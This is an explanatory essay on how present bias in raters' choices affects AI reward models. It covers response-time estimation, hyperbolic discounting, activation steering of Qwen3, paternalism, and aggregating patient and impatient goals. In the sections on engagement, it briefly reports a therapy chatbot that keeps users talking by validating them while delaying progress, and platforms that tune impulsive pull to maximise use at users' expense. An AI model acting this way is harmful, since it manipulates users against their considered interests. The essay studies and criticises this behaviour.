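Labels record which answer a rater chose but not how strongly the rater preferred it. Response time can provide some of that information. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) proposes a way to use both choices and response times, mainly through the drift diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates evidence for two options until the total for one reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is strong, so the person tends to choose sooner. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to the logistic rule that reward models already use.

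Let z be 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second, and let t be the response time. The method looks for a strength of preference, s, that minimises the average of

t × s²/2 − z × s.

For repeated choices between the same options, the minimum is at s equal to the average of z divided by the average of t. Suppose a rater chooses to wait for a larger payment in eight of ten such choices, taking three seconds on average. The average of z is 0.6, so s is 0.2 per second. For another rater who makes the same choices but takes six seconds on average, s is only 0.1 per second, a difference that the choices alone would not show.

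Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. They fitted the model to 100 choices from each person and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times to the choice data improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, making people appear more patient. If response times also raised the estimate of β, a developer who used only choices would overestimate present bias, and setting β to 1 would then overcorrect the scores.

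Rating software can easily record response times, but they may be hard to interpret. People take longer to read longer answers, whatever they think of them. A quick choice can also be careless, and Echenique and colleagues note that errors are often faster than correct responses when a task is difficult. They extend the model to allow for fast errors, but their test used payments, not chatbot answers. A developer would at least need to account for the length of each answer before treating speed as a sign of strong preference.

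### Agents that discount hyperbolically

A developer can build hyperbolic discounting into the system that acts on the scores instead of removing it from the scores. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues trained an agent to learn the value of its actions under many exponential discount factors at once, then combined the results to approximate hyperbolic discounting. The method works because the average of γ^t over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight with k = 1.

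Averaging the weights from just a few discount factors comes close to hyperbolic discounting. With γ equal to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average weight is 0.50 after one step, 0.33 after two and 0.19 after four, compared with hyperbolic weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20. After ten steps, the average is 0.08 and the hyperbolic weight is 0.09. Adding more discount factors would narrow the difference.

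This technique, which Knox and colleagues suggested for matching a policy to its raters, makes the policy discount more like people do, so it reproduces their inconsistency rather than correcting it. A hyperbolic agent that replans at every step would behave like the naive gym member.

### Steering a trained model

A developer can also change how a language model weighs immediate against delayed outcomes without retraining it. One method, activation steering, changes the model's activations, which are lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) used this method on Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. They gave the model 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and recorded its activations for both. One question about planning a project, for example,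 had answers about the next 30 days and the next ten years. They subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones to get a direction, then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model wrote new answers.

On 100 new questions of the same kind, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Strong steering at one layer of the network raised this to 93%, and equally strong steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 34%.

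The direction also affected choices about money, which had not been used to find it. Mráz and Shenk asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years. They estimated the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model was indifferent between them. Averaged over the delays, this ratio was 2.67 without steering, 1.12 with strong steering towards the long term and 8.34 with strong steering towards the short term.

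A random direction of the same size had much smaller effects that did not consistently follow the sign of the steering. This control matters because changing a network's activations can alter its choices for unrelated reasons. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered two language models away from several families of cognitive bias and reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. Random directions did nearly as well, so the reduction is weak evidence that their directions isolated the biases. The result for time preference in Qwen3 is more specific, although Mráz and Shenk caution that the model's long-term answers were often also more abstract and less urgent. They tested only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

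Steering can affect other abilities too. The strongest steering by Mráz and Shenk added a vector 36% to 63% as long as the activations it changed. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of commonsense checks that the model's plans passed, but very strong steering reduced it. Huang and colleagues found that steering against biases in judgement lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by less than one point. Using prompts to warn against these biases, instead of steering, slightly reduced accuracy on the judgement tasks.

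Even a precise increase in patience would not necessarily make a model consistent. Suppose steering reduces a hyperbolic discounter's k from 0.2 to 0.05 per day. It will now choose $100 in six days over $50 today, so the reversal from the first example disappears. But its preferences will still reverse for other sums. It will choose $90 today over $100 in six days, but will prefer the $100 if both payments are postponed by more than 34 days. Mráz and Shenk always offered an immediate payment, so their experiment could not detect such reversals.

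Steering the policy also leaves the reward model unchanged. If the reward model favours immediate benefits, any further training with it will push the policy back towards them. A developer could try steering the reward model itself, since it usually has the same kind of network as a language model. Scoring the same pairs of replies at several delays, before and after steering, would show whether the reversals had disappeared or only moved to different delays.

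## Which judgement should the reward model follow?

Reweighting labels, steering and setting β to 1 all move a reward model's scores towards a target the developer has to choose. The rater with β = 0.4 picked the full solution on the homework night, but picked the hints when choosing a month ahead. The rater already knew how each answer would affect the exam, so the developer can't settle which label to follow by giving the rater better information.

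### Four possible targets

The choice made in the moment comes from the person who has to do the work. On the night, the student knows how tired they are and what else is due, which nobody could know a month earlier. This target is also the easiest for the developer, who can use the labels as they are.

When someone plans in advance, the evening and the exam are both still in the future, so neither gets extra weight for being immediate. People sometimes take steps to protect such plans. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, mention savers who put money into Christmas accounts because they can't easily withdraw it for a summer holiday.

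People who judge after the outcome know the most about the consequences, and a false promise can no longer inflate their judgement, as the hindsight ratings of shopping advice showed. But by then the free evening is in the past, so someone who ignores what they have already given up would favour the hints even if they had added only one mark more than the solution.

The last candidate is a rule the person sets for themselves, such as "give me hints on weeknights unless I've been stuck for an hour". A rule covers many evenings at once and can allow for exceptions. Even a tempted student may accept one. With β = 0.4 and the values from the earlier example, the solution leads by 0.2 points tonight, while the hints lead by 1.6 points for the next homework night. If the student had to choose the same kind of answer for both nights, the hints would lead by 1.4 points.

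The student would like it even better to get the solution tonight and start getting hints next time. If the rule allows that exception, the student will want it again next time.

### The argument for removing present bias

Setting β to 1 amounts to following the advance plan. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The extra weight on the present is an error.
2. The long-run view is what the person really wants.
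3. A designer may act on that view.

Economists often build the first two into their models. The reading notes *O'Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on Paternalism* (2015) describe a paper on taxing unhealthy food in which O'Donoghue and Rabin treat a β below 1 as an error and favour the long-run self's preferences. They argue that economists shouldn't assume that becoming a heroin addict is best for someone merely because they chose it. This is a good reason to doubt that every choice serves the chooser, but we can't use it to identify which choices are mistakes.

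### Is the pattern an error?

A person promised $100 in six days may doubt that the money will come. If the promise has a known, constant risk λ of failing, it still holds after t days with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying the $100 by this probability is exponential discounting, with a daily discount factor γ = e^(−λ).

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked how people should discount if they don't know the risk. Fedus and colleagues set out his calculation. Suppose the person thinks low values of λ are likelier than high ones, following an exponential distribution with average k. Averaging the survival probability over every possible λ gives

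∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

The intuition behind the hyperbolic formula, according to *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018), is that a deal that has lasted 80 months is probably safe, so it will probably last to 100. A rater who takes $50 today over $100 in six days, but would choose the $100 if both payments were a month later, may therefore just be maximising expected money.

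Sozou's account explains choices made in one sitting, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it doesn't explain a change of mind and predicts the opposite. Suppose k is 0.2 per day and the person plans, a month ahead, to wait for the $100. If 30 days pass and neither promise has failed, the person has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the $100 survives another six days is now (1 + 0.2 × 30)/(1 + 0.2 × 36), or 85%. The person therefore values it at about $85 and sticks to the plan, whereas the hyperbolic discounter from the first example would value it at $45.50 and take the $50. Sozou's person resembles the 15 students in Halevy's experiment who failed the one-sitting test but kept to their plans.

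Labels from such people could still make a reward model reverse its advice as time passes. After 30 days, a user's question about whether to take $50 today or $100 in six days would look like any other request about those delays, so the model would favour the $50. The raters would wait for the $100, because the promise would already have held for a month. The model could reproduce their judgement only if its input included that fact.

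Doubt about payment probably doesn't explain all of the discounting in this example. With k = 0.2, the person would have to believe that a payment due in six days has a 55% chance of never arriving. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account assumes people value a delayed reward at its expected value, which leaves no role for disliking the wait. A developer could ask raters how likely they think they are to be paid. If a rater says 90% but values the $100 at $45.50, doubt explains about $10 of the reduction and something else explains the other $44.50.

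Cavatorta and Groom (2019) likewise treat doubt about whether a promise will be kept as a source of discounting in addition to pure time preference. A developer who removed both kinds of discounting would teach the reward model to recommend waiting for money that may never come.

Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation, which is based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, does produce a change of mind. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may eat the fruit first. In a version with made-up numbers, the raspberries are worth 10 points and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 20. The raspberries have a 40% chance of ripening early and the blackberries an 80% chance, spread evenly over the wait. The risk from crows is 10% a day, compounded continuously.

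On day 0, the blackberries are worth 5.6 points to the bird and the raspberries 4.7. If neither has ripened by day 9, the bird does better by switching to the raspberries, which are then worth 9.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the blackberries. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance of getting them early.

The same switch would be a mistake if the fruit could not ripen early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution shaped the urge to switch for typical cases, so the urge can mislead animals in unusual ones. They cite experiments in which pigeons chose between a small, early food reward and a larger, later one. The pigeons could switch afterwards unless they had pecked a key that disabled switching. Few used the key regularly at first, but many of those that kept switching to the smaller reward eventually learned to use it.

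A willingness to give up the option of switching is therefore better evidence of an error than the switch itself. The exam has a fixed date, so uncertainty about timing doesn't justify the student's change of mind. If the student would also have blocked the full solution in advance, the first premise looks sound in this case.

### Is the long-run view the real one?

People can misjudge what an experience will be like when they plan for it. A patient may decide to have dental work without an anaesthetic, then ask for one when the drilling starts. The later request is better informed because the patient now knows how much it hurts. A long-run plan may also be consistent but leave out something the person values, as when someone postpones every holiday for the sake of work.

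There may not be a single long-run view either. The student with k = 0.2 per day who values the exam benefit at three times the free evening prefers the hints six days before the homework night, but prefers the solution five days before. A developer who wants the reward model to follow the student's plan therefore has to specify when the student should make it.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, doubts that people have "true preferences" waiting to be discovered. He thinks we probably combine the many aspects of our experience into an overall judgement only when something calls for one, such as a choice or a question. He would still base welfare on people's choices, but defer to only some of them. On this view, the labels from tonight and from last month are two separate judgements, and neither is an inaccurate report of an underlying true preference. Mitrouchev and Buonomo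 argue that which self has authority over the others depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time.

The advance plan has a stronger defence when choices repeat. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2015) treats a person as a series of selves and gives a Pareto argument for following the earliest one, meaning that doing so leaves no self worse off. The argument holds only when there are enough decision points, but three are sometimes enough.

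The student example shows how such an argument can work. If the student uses hints on two homework nights before the exam, the self on the first night gains 1.4 points overall, as calculated above. The self on the second night gives up 0.2 points but benefits from the first night's hints, which add 7 exam points, worth 2.8 after discounting, so it also gains overall. With only one homework night, the self on that night loses 0.2 points and gets nothing in return, so the argument gives no reason to override a one-off choice.

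### May a designer act on it?

If the first two premises hold for a particular student, the developer could have the assistant recommend hints but give the solution on request, or have it refuse to give the solution at all. Recommending hints is much easier to justify, because the student can still decide. Even so, a change to a reward model's scores may affect every user, and unlike a tax on crisps, it has no published rate that people can dispute.

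The amount of discounting the developer removes also matters. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1* responds to the view that any discounting of future utility is irrational. A developer who accepted that view would set both β and δ to 1, and would override the preferences of people who discount steeply but consistently and have never gone back on a plan.

Leaving the scores alone also favours one judgement, however, because a reward model trained on labels from the homework night learns what the student prefers that night. The developer can avoid choosing for the user by letting the user set a rule, but must then decide how easily the user can cancel it. A tempted student will cancel if cancellation takes effect at once, but making it impossible would bind even a student who is ill. A one-day delay would be enough for the student with β = 0.4, who prefers hints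 for any night but the present one, while the hyperbolic student would need about six days.

### When behaviour stands in for judgement

Developers can also learn from what users do, such as how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, although the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

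In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and sees one item after another. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides. It still has an interest in more items with probability q after each one, and once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of an item before then, and W the value of what the user could be doing instead. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items is

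1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the considered side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered side foresees all this and stays away if the benefit would be negative. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Pull on the impulsive side, p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

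A platform that adjusts p to maximise consumption will stop at 0.8, where the user gets no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever p is the only thing that changes. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

Session length alone can't reveal the problem. If p were 0 and q were 5/6, the user would also consume six items on average, but with a benefit of 12. A platform should not always minimise p, because appealing content may also be more valuable. If v rises from 3 to 3 + p in the example, the user's benefit peaks when p is about 0.29, while engagement peaks when p is about 0.85.

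Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay. At p = 0.8, the user wanted two items and consumed six. The gap of four equals p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate p from the gap. The platform shouldn't simply minimise the gap, because it is also zero when nobody visits.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how a well-meaning developer can harm users by treating behaviour as preference. It can't support the second premise of the argument for debiasing, because they choose to count the considered side's preferences as the real ones. The impulsive side also doesn't discount the future in the usual sense, since it reacts only to the current item and gives the future no weight.

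### Leaving the correction to users

A user could try to teach the algorithm by ignoring tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The algorithm maximises listening time, so it tends to play the singer. By refusing a song, the person shows the algorithm what they want but gives up some enjoyment now.

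Let r(b) be the reward from calm music and r(a) the smaller reward from the singer. When other users' tastes make the algorithm hard to influence, the person will refuse the singer only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

The left side is the person's effective horizon. With rewards of 10 and 8, this horizon must exceed five interactions, so γ must be above 0.8. If the rewards were 10 and 9, it would have to exceed ten.

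Shirali's users discount exponentially. Present bias would make the task harder, because the users who most need to correct the algorithm would be the least likely to do so. Take a person with γ = 0.9, who passes the test with rewards of 10 and 8, and suppose that one refusal is enough to change the algorithm's behaviour permanently. Refusing gives up 8 points now for 2 extra points at every later step, worth 18 in total after discounting. With β = 0.4, those 18 points shrink to 7.2, which is less than 8, so the person plays the singer.

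A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can help by letting the person communicate a preference without refusing every tempting item. If the singer holds the person's attention twice as long as calm music does, and the click subtracts 1 point from the person's reward, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots, including a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying progress. The analysis is theoretical and assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm has access to their strategies.

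### Combining a patient goal with an impatient one

Even a developer who wants to respect both sides of a person can't simply add their rewards together. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows why with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 points, discounted with γ = 0.5 per day. Work earns 0.3 points, discounted with γ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

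| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table, even though each goal is consistent by itself.

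A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The agent is in the same state every day, so a Markovian reward with a single discount factor always has an optimal policy that repeats one action. Such a reward therefore can't make playing once and then working the only optimal plan.

Pitis proves a general version of this result. He requires the combined preferences to follow the standard axioms of expected utility, to stay consistent over time, and to rank two plans equally whenever they are equally good for every separate goal. These conditions make the combined value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. When plans are evaluated today, tomorrow's values have weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. A reward that ignores history must use w₁ and w₂ again tomorrow, multiplied by some common discount factor. The two sets of weights agree only if γ₁ = γ₂.

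Giving both goals the same discount factor makes things worse in this example. Play earns more per day than work, so with any shared factor the best plan is to play forever. The impatient goal mattered little in the long run only because its rewards were discounted steeply.

Another response is to keep using today's preferences on later days, which is how Pitis restores consistency. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight on each goal by that goal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent works. Recording these weights adds only one number per goal to the state.

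The objection to freezing is that it nearly eliminates play. After ten days, play's weight relative to work is about 0.3% of its starting value. Freezing also applies the first day's preferences to every later day, even if the person changes.

A developer could instead design a reward that roughly preserves the person's usual mix of work and play. This suits someone who regards an occasional day off as part of who they are. But this agent's habit is to play every day, so preserving it would preserve the problem. Asking people how they see themselves might help, though their answers may not describe how they actually decide.

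Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually replaces the inherited weights with the current ones. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the inherited weights is kept at each step. He tests it on an agent whose tastes shift over ten days towards enjoying play only occasionally. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 to the first day's self. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan takes later selves' preferences into account, and the first day's self loses only 0.002. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days in a row before settling into the same pattern, which is worth 2.635 to the first day's self.

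The theorem also applies to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot but are not equally patient. Pooling raters raises the same difficulty, even if each rater is consistent. Pitis leaves open how to set the overall discount factor, and calls this a question about values.

A reward model given only tonight's request can't distinguish the student's rare night off from the fifth in a row. The request would have to include the student's history, which could be as simple as the number of homework nights since the last full solution, and raters would have to judge examples in which that number varied.
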